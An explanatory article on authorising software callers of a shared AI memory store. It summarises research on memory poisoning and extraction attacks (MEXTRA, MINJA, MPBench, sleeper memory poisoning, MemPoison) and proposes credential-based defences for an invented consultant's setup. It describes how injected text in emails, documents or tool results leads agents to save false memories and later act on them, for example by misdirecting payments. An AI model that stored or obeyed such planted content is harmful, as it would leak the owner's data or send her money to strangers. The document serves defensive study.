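# Trust and authorisation for software callers of a shared AI memory

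## What a shared AI memory is and what a single-user design assumes

A large language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers add a memory store. This is a database outside the model that keeps entries between sessions and returns them in response to queries. Each entry is a piece of text, such as "prefers invoices as PDFs", plus metadata such as the date it was written. The owner is the person or organisation the memory belongs to.

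In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, the owner types a message, the model answers with some help from the store, and the owner reads the answer. An agent, by contrast, is a program in which a model works through a task by itself, calling tools such as a web browser or a payment service. An orchestrator splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents, a sub-agent does one of those parts, and an unattended agent acts without a person checking each result. The memory is shared once several such programs read and write one store on the owner's behalf.

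Most memory software was not designed for that situation. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that most approaches assume "a monolithic, single-user context". *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses the term "single-user assumption" for arranging an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. It attributes the assumption partly to standard chat templates, which usually put all human input under a single "user" role and so give a second person no separate role. The review covers other people who become involved, such as relatives and bystanders, but excludes studies in which only programs interact. Programs create a different problem for the single-user assumption, because they can query a store all night and act on the results.

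### From conversation to entry and back

Suppose the owner types, "Norwood Print sent their details, the account number is 20417733." Most of a chat transcript is useless a month later, so the memory software has a model extract the statements worth keeping, then writes them to the store. The software usually tidies the stored entries afterwards. Neo4j, a database company, says its experimental hosted memory service handles storage, entity extraction (picking out the people, firms and places in a text), deduplication, embedding, background compression and context retrieval. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report that proposes a design for personal memory, divides the process into observation, digestion and serving. In that design, an entry holds human-readable text, a timestamp, a source, a category and a confidence value, which estimates how likely the entry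 is to be true.

Extraction can introduce errors before anything reaches the database. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, gives the example of a user who picks Python for one prototype. A poor extractor can wrongly store this choice as a permanent preference.

Reading works by matching. An embedding model turns each entry's text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same to the query. The software then scores each entry, commonly by cosine similarity. For a query vector q and an entry vector e:

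similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, but this example uses three. The query "Where do I pay Norwood Print?" has the vector (1, 2, 0), the entry with the account number has (2, 3, 1), and an entry about the owner's favourite train seat has (0, 1, 3). The account entry scores 8 / (√5 × √14), about 0.96. The train seat entry scores 2 / (√5 × √10), about 0.28. The software takes the highest-scoring entries, up to a cap, and pastes them into the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. In Neo4j's *Self-hosted Python MCP reference*, the default cap is ten items for each type of memory.

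The formula uses only the query and the text of the entry to score relevance, meaning how closely the two match. Who sent the query, who wrote the entry and whether the entry is true don't affect the score, so a wrong account number for Norwood Print would score about as well as the right one. The score is also an imperfect measure of relevance. AAIF notes that similarity search can return related information without the exact information required, and that keyword search often works better for exact identifiers.

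Some stores don't retrieve text by similarity. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory for the company's hosted agents as a directory of text files, which the agent opens and edits with ordinary file tools. A note in the agent's instructions lists where each store is. As with similarity-based stores, something writes text in one session and a model works from it in a later one.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

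Security engineers use "principal" for any person or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Chen and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a user whose goals the assistant is meant to serve. The caller is the principal making a particular request. When the owner asks a question in chat, the software usually treats the owner as the caller. When a sub-agent sends a query at an orchestrator's request, the caller is the sub-agent, even if a message from the owner started the job.

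Authentication means establishing who the caller is, and authorisation means deciding what that caller may do. People often confuse the two, and memory software makes this easy because so many of its functions accept a user's name. Neo4j's *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads* shows a developer how to attach the label "sara-demo" to a preference and later fetch the preferences linked to it. A program that sends this label has shown only that it knows the label. The guide sets up neither user authentication nor database access control, and it warns developers not to accept another user's identifier straight from an untrusted request. If an earlier check had proved that the program works for Sara, authentication would be complete, but the system would still have to decide whether the program may see her bank details. A system that grants requests without either check relies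 on implicit trust.

Prompt injection gets around these checks. A model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. It may therefore follow a sentence planted in a web page or an email, such as "save the following to memory", as if its user had written it. The attacker needs no password, because the program that carries out the instruction already has one. If the instruction is to store something false, the result is memory poisoning.

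### Four assumptions

A store built for one person in a chat window rests on four beliefs, which its designers may never have written down:

1. The caller is the owner.
2. Whoever may connect may read everything.
3. What stands in the store is the owner's own word.
4. A person reads the result before anything happens.

A single-user design assumes that the caller is the memory's owner. This was nearly always true in a chat product, where the owner had logged in to an account and nobody else was typing. Model Context Protocol's *Knowledge Graph Memory Server* largely keeps this assumption. It is a small memory store that uses the protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its sample prompt instructs the model to "assume that you are interacting with default_user". Clients that use the July 2026 version of the protocol send an identity with each request,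 but the server offers them the same tools as older clients, and none of those tools takes the caller's identity as an input. Model Context Protocol presents its reference servers as teaching examples rather than production-ready software, but developers still install this one. Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-memory*, the download page for an April 2025 version, showed 54,835 downloads a week.

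When a memory has only one user, it makes sense to let every connection read everything. An owner can't leak secrets to himself, and an assistant that withheld half his notes would be less useful. The same memory server has a tool that needs no input and returns the entire store. Several programs can share one of its files, and a lock makes them take turns writing so that no writes are lost, but the lock doesn't control which program may read what.

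Commercial products draw more boundaries, though sometimes not where a developer would expect. In Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, the boundary is the workspace or database, and a caller with access to it may be able to read far more than its own conversation. A session identifier organises records but does not make them private, and one search function accepts a session identifier without filtering by it. Neo4j documents all of this and leaves authorisation to the application developer. *When your agents share a brain*, a worked example by Neo4j product manager Lyon, builds a financial system with an orchestrator, an agent that vets new customers and an agent that assesses credit. All three get the same tools, set up with the same database password, and each can read what the others write. Lyon presents this as the selling point, and it suits the example's purpose because a warning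 about a customer reaches the credit agent without anyone having to forward it. He adds that the database's access controls can restrict each agent to minimal permissions, but the sample code sets no such limits.

Other vendors have gone further. Zep, for example, has a person sign in, issues a short-lived access token, and does not let the caller choose which project's memory a request reads.

The assumption that the store holds the owner's own word is roughly right when everything in it comes from messages the owner typed. It only partly fits ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves some details because the user explicitly asked it to, and others on its own as useful context. Depending on plan and region, the wider memory can also draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail, where the messages are mostly other people's writing.

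When agents use a memory store, its owner may write very little of it. Agents do write-back, which means storing their own output in the memory they read from. On Anthropic's platform a session can do this by default, because a store attaches with both read and write access unless the developer chooses read-only. Anthropic keeps a version of every change and attributes an agent's writes to the session that made them. The Model Context Protocol server records much less, since its entries have a name, a type and a list of statements but no field for the writer. Anthropic's log helps a developer trace an entry's origin, but the agent in the next session just opens a file. As a result, after a successful prompt injection, later sessions read the malicious content "as trusted memory", according to a June 2026 version of the same documentation.

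The last assumption, that a person reads the result first, made the other three tolerable. A wrong memory in a chat assistant produces an odd answer, and the owner sees it and corrects it. ChatGPT still works this way much of the time. It may list, below a response, the past chats, files or emails that contributed to it, though the list may not show every factor. Lyon's credit agent, by contrast, reads the earlier findings, makes a credit decision and writes it to the shared store. A compliance officer can then trace the decision back to its sources, which helps with auditing, but the developer has to add any human approval before the decision.

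### A consultant and three programs

An invented example, used again in later sections, illustrates these differences. An independent consultant keeps one memory store for her whole business. Four callers use it, all with the same access key.

| Caller | When it runs | What it does with the store |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant, in chat | During the working day | Asks questions, dictates facts, reads every answer |
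| Orchestrator | When she gives it a large job | Reads notes to plan the job, passes extracts to sub-agents, writes a summary at the end |
| Research sub-agent | When the orchestrator calls it | Reads background notes, browses the web, writes its findings back |
| Billing agent | Every night at 2 a.m. | Reads supplier details and amounts due, then sends payments with nobody watching |

One entry holds the bank account number of Norwood Print, a supplier. The consultant dictated it in March with the supplier's letter in front of her. As long as she is the only caller, all four assumptions hold for that entry. She is the owner, she is allowed to see the number, she supplied it, and she would look at it before paying anyone.

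None of the three programs is the consultant, so the assumption that the caller is the owner is false for all of them. This can expose her data even when a program is working on a job she asked for, as the orchestrator is. Suppose the job is to plan a stand at a trade fair. The orchestrator queries the store for "Norwood Print" to find old quotes on banners, and the account number comes back too, because it matches the query well. The number is now in the orchestrator's context and may end up in the background notes for the research sub-agent. The rule that any connection may read everything also fails here, because the consultant wouldn't mind seeing her own supplier's account number but never decided that a program browsing the open web should have it.

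The research sub-agent can also write entries that don't come from the owner. It finds a web page about a printing firm with nearly the same name, mistakes it for the supplier, and saves an entry with the account number printed there. This is the sort of mistake a tired assistant makes, and it involves no attack. The store now holds two account numbers for Norwood Print, one from a letter and one from a stranger's website, and the entries look alike if they have no field for the writer.

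At 2 a.m. the billing agent looks up Norwood Print's account number and gets two numbers. The consultant would have seen both on her screen and stopped to look for the letter. A single-user design assumes that a person reads the result before anything happens, but the billing agent makes a payment before anyone has read it. Unlike the other two programs, it has a legitimate need for the account number, so hiding the entry from it would only stop the supplier from being paid.

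## How trusting every caller fails

The consultant's research sub-agent put a stranger's account number into her store by mistake. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often outsiders can do the same on purpose, and how often they can extract private entries. Outsiders can extract these entries because anyone who can connect can read everything. Planting entries works because the software treats everything in the store as if it came from the owner, and it does the most damage when an agent acts before a person has read the result.

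### Reading other people's records

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced an attack called MEXTRA and tested it on two agents that keep past jobs as worked examples. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and an agent built on the RAP method shops on a simulated retail site. Both ran on GPT-4o. Each agent's memory held 200 records, each pairing a past request with the agent's solution. The requests came from research datasets and stood in for real users' private queries.

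The attacker had no access to the database or the model, but could send queries like any user and knew roughly what the agent was for. As usual, the agent fetched the most similar past records for each query, four for EHRAgent and three for RAP, and put them in the model's context. The attacker's queries asked the agent to return the past requests in those records, in a form it could produce during normal work. Thirty queries recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP.

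The agents disclosed almost every record that the attacker's queries retrieved. Thirty queries at four records each could have retrieved 120 different records from EHRAgent's memory, but the queries resembled one another and retrieved only 55. The agent disclosed 50 of those, a quarter of the store. RAP disclosed 26 of the 27 records retrieved from its memory. The records that weren't retrieved stayed private because the attacker's queries didn't happen to resemble them, and the study found that sending more queries recovered more. The search method also affected how many records leaked, though nobody chose it for security. EHRAgent normally compares queries by edit distance, the number of character changes that turn one text into another. When the researchers switched it to comparing meanings with a small embedding model, the number of disclosed records fell from 50 to 20.

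Neither agent's search accounts for who is asking. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a later experiment, MemLeak, which traced leaks between users to the same cause, a pooled search that returned another user's entries. In tests with synthetic users, any one of three ownership checks could block this kind of leak.

Existing ways of isolating one user's memory from another's failed to prevent SPORE, an attack described in *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). The attack comes from an outside tool that the agent calls. The model's context holds both retrieved memories and the list of available tools, and the model writes the inputs sent to the tool, so those inputs can include stored text. SPORE also uses the memory to keep influencing the agent in later sessions. It recovered up to 80.0% of records with unlimited triggers and 47.0% with 20 triggers from users.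 The agent is allowed to read the records but the tool's operator isn't, which makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

MEXTRA is relevant to the consultant even though she is her store's only human user, because her orchestrator and research sub-agent can query the store too. The sub-agent reads web pages written by strangers. If one of those pages causes it to request supplier details, the store will return them.

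### Writing into another user's memory

MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) attacks an agent's memory by writing to it, whereas MEXTRA reads from it. As Sharma (2026) describes it in *SMSR*, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker's queries lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning and save it. When somebody else later asks about something similar, the agent retrieves that reasoning as an example to follow. Sharma reports that about 98% of attempts got an entry into memory, in shared agents running GPT-4 and Claude, and that the attack's success rates ranged from roughly 76% to 99%. In Sharma's own end-to-end test on invented company knowledge bases (n = 150), a query-only attack succeeded 65.3% of the time against an undefended agent.

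Sharma distinguishes an intruder who writes to the database without credentials, perhaps through a misconfiguration, from a legitimate user who poisons it through normal use. Authentication keeps out the intruder, but it wouldn't have stopped this attacker, because he had a login.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticises this early work for relying on "impractical adversarial models". AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, requires the attacker to be able to write directly to the memory. MINJA requires him to be able to talk to the victim's agent, which for a personal assistant means having the victim's password. An attacker with the password to the consultant's assistant could ask it to pay him without poisoning its memory first.

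The objection is good for a store with a single owner, but weaker for a customer-service agent, where any customer may type anything and all the customers may share one memory. In both cases, the useful test is to remove the access and see whether poisoning still works, as several teams did in 2026.

### Poisoning through ordinary email, files and web pages

Torres and colleagues built an office assistant that reads its user's email and calendar, and tested it against an attacker who could only send messages. The user was honest, the accounts were secure, and no outsider had direct access to the memory store. They tried five published memory designs with four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) in 16 scenarios, repeating each five times, for 80 runs per pairing of design and model. In one scenario, the attacker claims by email that a colleague has a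 new address, and the assistant later sends mail meant for that colleague to the attacker.

About 98% of the false entries got into memory, because most of these designs keep something from every message that arrives. The attacker needed little trickery and had only the access that anyone with an email address has. The activation rate, meaning how often a planted entry then changed what the agent did, averaged about 60%. It was lowest, at 28%, for ExpeL, a design that treats memories as past examples rather than facts. The test used a simulated office and mostly small models, so a real assistant might do better or worse.

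An agent can pass the usual security tests and still fail this one. Torres and colleagues also tried a standard prompt-injection text from an existing benchmark, and it almost always failed against most of the same agents. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) similarly reports that leading agents mostly resisted attacks within a single interaction but remained vulnerable when planted content took effect during a later, unrelated request.

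How does a sentence in somebody's email become a memory? Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four write channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** Something in the context tells the agent to remember a statement, and the agent stores it as given.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's system prompt, its permanent instructions from the developer, tells it to save anything relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
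- **Compaction.** When the context fills up or a session ends, the model condenses the history into a summary and saves that.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a finished job into a reusable set of steps, often called a skill.

Only the first channel needs an instruction, so a rule against obeying instructions from strangers leaves the other three open. Compaction also makes it easy to lose track of where a claim came from, because the summary mixes the owner's words with text from a web page. Untrusted content is laundered when it loses its mark in this way.

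The same researchers built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in six attack classes, and ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. The attacker controlled only outside material such as a web page, a file or an email, and couldn't see the memory, write to it directly or pose as the user. The "written" columns below give the share of cases in which the false instruction reached memory. The "used later" columns give the share of those cases in which the agent's behaviour in a new session reflected the instruction.

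| What enters | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: written | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| An instruction that waits for an ordinary reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| A claim repeated often enough to survive compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
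| A false fact that reads like normal reference material | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A job with a harmful step, saved as a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The attacker needs both stages to work. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the rows gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both systems ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more readily and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it remember but also makes it easy to poison. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

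For email, Slack and web browsing, MPBench gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted outside data, which may have made the agent more careful than it would be in real use. MPBench also tested only one model and left out stores that several users share, so the failures it found are all in memories with one honest owner.

Filtering the input catches some of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors of prompt injection, and the best, PromptArmor, flagged 67.67% of the attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. It caught 84.44% of the attacks that contained recognisable patterns but only 42.50% of those that looked like legitimate content. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with PromptArmor, which detected 85% of their attacks when the wording was commanding and 6% when it was polite or descriptive. This is roughly what one should expect, because a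 filter that checks only the text can't distinguish "Our bank details have changed" written by Norwood Print from the same sentence written by a thief.

### Sleeper memories in commercial assistants

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested models from the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Kimi and DeepSeek, against an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The memory then lies dormant until a later conversation makes it relevant.

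They paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations. In 500 of them the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters, and in 200 it aimed at an action, such as a tool call. When the model managed its own memory, the write rates were:

| Model | Preferences and beliefs (500) | Actions (200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |
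| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant than the other models to saving memories about actions, and when it did not save a memory, it more often refused explicitly. The software around a model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's own product, but much less in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently.

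In the second half of the test, which used 400 of the goals, the team mixed successfully planted memories with harmless ones in a store and opened new conversations. When the user's request was on a related subject, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the planted one 90–98% of the time. Once an action memory was in the context for a related request, the agent acted on it in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, it did so in 6–17% of cases.

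The often-quoted 60–89% range excludes attacks that failed at an earlier stage. When the researchers chained all the stages for related requests, end-to-end success was 41.0–73.9% for preferences and beliefs, and 3.0–66.0% for actions. Those rates are still too high for anyone whose agent sends payments unattended.

The team also tried the attack by hand on live websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. Every attempt used an attack that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the weakness exists in the products but don't measure how often a fresh attack would work there. The live tests did not include Gemini, so the evidence on it comes only from the researchers' own set-up.

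Developers can tell a model not to form memories from outside documents, which helps some models a great deal. With an optimised warning in the system prompt, Kimi's write rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 95.0% to 6.2%. When researchers adapted the attack to the warning, the rate rose again to 64.6%, while Claude's and Gemini's rates stayed at zero. A warning is worth having, but its effect depends so much on the model and the attacker that it's a poor substitute for checking who wrote an entry.

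### How far one entry reaches

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested in *MemoryDojo* whether a planted memory keeps affecting an agent as it learns more. They inserted one hostile passage into one tool result, the only thing the attacker controlled, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary work. They built 155 task sequences in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and ran them on five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6 Luna.

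They report two measures:

behavioural reach = runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in a later session / all runs

task-level reach = later tasks on which it did so / all later tasks

In 93 sequences that each stayed within one kind of work, behavioural reach ranged from 14.52% with the memory system Mem0 to 45.70% with another, A-MEM. Task-level reach ranged from about 8% to 21%. The team then had a second model refine the hostile text, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs, and behavioural reach rose to between 30.11% and 70.97%. The figures for the unrefined attacks are the fairer estimate for a stranger who sends one email, because the refined attacks assume that the attacker knows which memory software the victim uses.

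A long, harmless history weakens the attack. Yang and colleagues filled the memories with around 50 earlier conversations before running 31 mixed sequences, each with four different attack goals. The attack then had no later effect on Letta, another of the systems. With Memora, 45.16% of the runs still went wrong at least once, although the attack affected only about 5% of individual tasks. So an established user is less likely than a new one to be affected on any given task, but may still be affected eventually.

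An agent that retrieves the planted entry and acts on it may also record the action in a new entry that carries the same instruction. In A-MEM, before any refinement, about 40% of the retrievals that returned hostile content included at least one of these derived entries.

The risk of trusting every caller is greater when several agents share a store. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,227 cases on ten models and three kinds of memory, repeating the runs five times. The attacker could work through user messages, tool results or messages from other agents. Without defences, an average of 62.55% of answers matched what the attacker wanted, though the same models answered 94.40% of the questions correctly with a clean memory. Tool results and other agents' messages, the two sources that fill an orchestrator's store, consistently did more harm than the user's own messages.

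Gao and colleagues also show why inspecting each new entry isn't enough. Checking entries for consistency before storage cut the overall rate to 20.09%, and cut the rate for a single, plainly false entry from 45.37% to 4.77%. But the rate was still 22.54% when the attacker split a claim across several innocent-looking entries, and 27.80% when the attacker wrote an entry that matters only in a particular situation. More broadly, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, says corrupt data can spread through a shared memory faster than each agent's own safety checks can contain it, "because each agent trusts the substrate".

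The rates in these studies vary too much to average usefully. They count different things and depend heavily on how readily the memory saves and loads. But they settle the objection about access. Attackers without a password generally succeed less often than in MINJA, and much less often on a cautious system like OpenClaw. On most of the systems tested, though, a stranger whose words the agent reads in normal work still succeeds often enough to matter.

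### Contamination with no attacker

Some failures happen without a hostile party. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group that shares one agent. A member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves her preferred methods and settings to a common playbook for future use. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals her unpublished work. This is a thought experiment, but memory software does each of the agent's steps by design.

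Labels may not prevent such mix-ups. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received other users' preferences alongside the current user's. Labels identified whose preference each was, and the instructions made the current user's preferences authoritative and everyone else's only weak hints. In a coding test, the prompt explicitly said that other users' rules must not override the current user's.

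Agents still overrode the labels in some cases. They wrote code that followed another user's naming convention and broke the rule of the person they were working for. In a test built around everyday services, the failures involved another user's order for the same drink served hot and another user's preference for business-class flights. The study includes two confirmed examples from each of its two benchmarks. To confirm each example, a model judged the same case three more times and reached the same verdict each time, which is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. The examples show that the error happens with labels in place, but not how often.

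Shared memories also hold credentials, and misusing those can do more harm than serving a drink at the wrong temperature. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that misuse one user's account while working for another, and how the record of who owns a credential affects this misuse.

A store with one owner can have the same problem, because one owner may have several sets of obligations. Suppose one of the consultant's clients wants every quote in euros, and the orchestrator saves that as a preference. Six weeks later it prepares a quote for a client in Leeds. The entry is true, the consultant's own program wrote it, and nobody meant any harm, but it belongs to a different job.

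### When implicit trust is good enough

Leaving out all the checks can be reasonable for a developer who keeps a memory file on her own laptop, types everything that goes into it, and has one local assistant read it, with no browser, inbox or other outside connection. A hostile program running under her account could probably open the file directly, so a password between her assistant and her notes would protect very little. It would also give her another secret to manage and another thing that could break. The Model Context Protocol's small memory server, which doesn't check who is calling, suits her well.

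The attacks in this section would have no entry point. MEXTRA and MINJA need somebody else who can query the agent. SPORE needs an outside tool. The attacks in the poisoning studies need an email, a document or a tool result from another person. Ordinary errors, such as a badly extracted preference, could still occur, but the user will probably notice them because she reads every answer.

Implicit trust holds when one person uses the store, nobody else's text can reach a model that writes to it, and the user sees the output before anything acts on it. People tend to overlook that the second condition can fail without a network connection, for example when a supplier's PDF arrives on a memory stick. Pulipaka and colleagues needed only a document that the user had asked the assistant to read, and an offline assistant can also read documents.

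Torres and colleagues gave their assistant an honest user, a sealed store and secure accounts, which is nearly everything a defender of implicit trust would ask for. They then let it read the mail, and some of what it wrote to the store came from someone else. An identity check would still have passed every request, because each one came from the user's real agent.

People also leave the safe case without deciding to. A memory starts as private notes, then its owner connects an email account for convenience, and the next month an agent starts using it to pay invoices, all with the store's settings unchanged since the first day.

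## Establishing who is calling and for whom

The consultant's four callers share one access key, so her store can't distinguish her own questions from the billing agent's queries. Giving each program its own login solves only part of the problem, because one program may do several jobs that need different entries. The orchestrator, for example, may plan a trade fair in the morning and draft a client's contract in the afternoon. Each request therefore needs to identify the program making it, whom the program is acting for, and the job it is doing.

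### Types of principal

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sorts principals into five layers: the human user, the operator who sets up the agent, the orchestrator, its sub-agents, and the tools they call. The table below adapts those layers to a memory store, with the operator renamed "administrator" and unattended agents given their own row because nobody checks their work before it takes effect. The answers are sensible defaults for a small business, and a larger organisation might choose others.

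| Principal | Who answers for it | How long it lives | Does a person see its output? | May it delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The owner | As long as the store | Yes | Yes, any permission she holds |
| Administrator | The person or firm that runs the store | Until the owner or firm closes the account | Only if someone reviews the log of changes | May set up other callers, but gains no right to read entries by doing so |
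| Orchestrator | Whoever gave it the job | One job | The final result, seldom the steps | Yes, within the job's permissions |
| Sub-agent | Whoever gave the orchestrator the job | One part of a job | Seldom, because its output goes to the orchestrator | No, unless its grant allows a further handover |
| Unattended agent | Whoever scheduled it | Years for the service, minutes for each run | Not before it acts | Only to helpers that the owner approved in advance |
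| Tool or outside source | Its provider, or nobody in the case of many web pages | Outside the owner's control | Only if an agent passes it on | No |

The table includes web pages because their text can steer programs that have permissions. A web page isn't strictly a principal, since nobody grants it permissions. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and that the messages may contain a stranger's instructions.

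Sub-agents' lifetimes are easy to get wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", sub-agents that keep running after someone has stopped the agent supervising them. If the consultant cancels the trade-fair job at noon, her research sub-agent may still be writing to the store at one o'clock. She could cut it off by cancelling the shared key, but that would also lock out her and the billing agent.

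### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy describes it in the 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Hardy's team wanted it to record which language features people used in a statistics file there, so they gave it permission to write to any file in the directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records. Users could ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

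Every check worked as designed. The operating system correctly identified the compiler, which did have permission. The user didn't, but the operating system couldn't tell that the user had chosen the file. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the directory permission and the user who ran it, and couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular file.

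The compiler couldn't have solved this by rejecting suspicious file names, because some users had good reason to write to SYSX and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one there. The team added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who can't write to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it.

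Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives an exact definition. For a user U, a deputy D, an operation o and a resource r, a confused deputy occurs when:

1. U lacks permission for (o, r).
2. D has permission for (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. D performs (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

In Hardy's story, o is writing and r is the billing file.

### From reading invoices to paying one

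Agents can repeat the compiler's mistake with money. Surapani and colleagues trace the path in six steps, here with a payment as the harmful action:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent, without the restriction that this job only involves reading.
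5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and sends the money.
6. The payment service confirms who is calling, but can't tell that a stranger's message led to the call.

Authentication succeeds at step 6 because the finance sub-agent really is the caller, so a longer password or a hardware key would not change the result. The failure happens at step 4, when a job that allowed only reading turns into a request to pay.

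Adding the user's name to the request wouldn't help much either. She is presumably entitled to pay invoices, so a payment service that checked her permissions would find nothing wrong. But she never authorised a payment as part of this job, so the credential has to identify the job as well as the person.

An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. The compiler always treated a file name as a file name, but a model may treat a sentence in an invoice as data on one run and as an instruction on the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers don't generally train models to question a user's authority, so a sub-agent tends to accept whatever the orchestrator sends it. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) set out the information an ideal check would need, including which input led the agent to act and where that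 input came from. Developers can only infer the first from a neural network's behaviour. Limiting what the job may do is more practical, because the limit holds even when nobody can work out which sentence caused the request.

### A checked identity and a credential for one task

The store's server should identify the caller by a credential it has verified and ignore any name in the request, because a prompt injection can supply a name as easily as the consultant can. Her first step is to replace the shared key with a separate credential for each of the four callers. She then has to make sure that the store uses the caller's identity when it searches, since identifying the caller has no effect otherwise.

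Many services don't establish who is calling. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote servers for the Model Context Protocol offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to an account, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

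A separate permanent key for each agent is still a weak credential, because anyone who copies the key can use it and it carries no information about the current job. Many cloud platforms can instead verify which program is running, a feature called workload identity. This is better evidence of who is calling, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, the store also needs evidence of which user and task the program is acting for.

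When a job starts, the agent proves its workload identity to an issuing service. The service then looks at the user, the policy and the action requested, and issues a task credential for that job alone. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping it separate from the workload identity credential, which could otherwise become a master key.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock suggests that the second credential should identify the agent, the person it works for and the task, and expire no later than the task ends. A person or a trusted system defines a template for each kind of task in advance, and the agent can't negotiate a wider one while it runs. The consultant would need one template for trade-fair planning and another for the nightly payments, however many times each job runs.

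Short token lifetimes help, but a token may still outlast the agent's job or expire halfway through it. The permissions in ordinary OAuth tokens are also coarse. For example, "email.send" does not restrict who may receive the email or what it may contain.

### Recording who acts for whom

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard with the number RFC 8693, define how a program trades one token for another. Suppose the orchestrator calls the research sub-agent and passes along a token for the trade-fair job. The sub-agent sends that token to the issuing server as the "subject token", which represents the person the work is for. It adds an "actor token" that represents itself. If the server approves, it can issue a new token with contents such as these:

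```
{
  "sub": "consultant",
  "scope": "read:fair-notes write:notes",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The "sub" field at the top identifies the consultant, and the first "act" field identifies the program now acting for her. The nested "act" field records the orchestrator as an earlier actor. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

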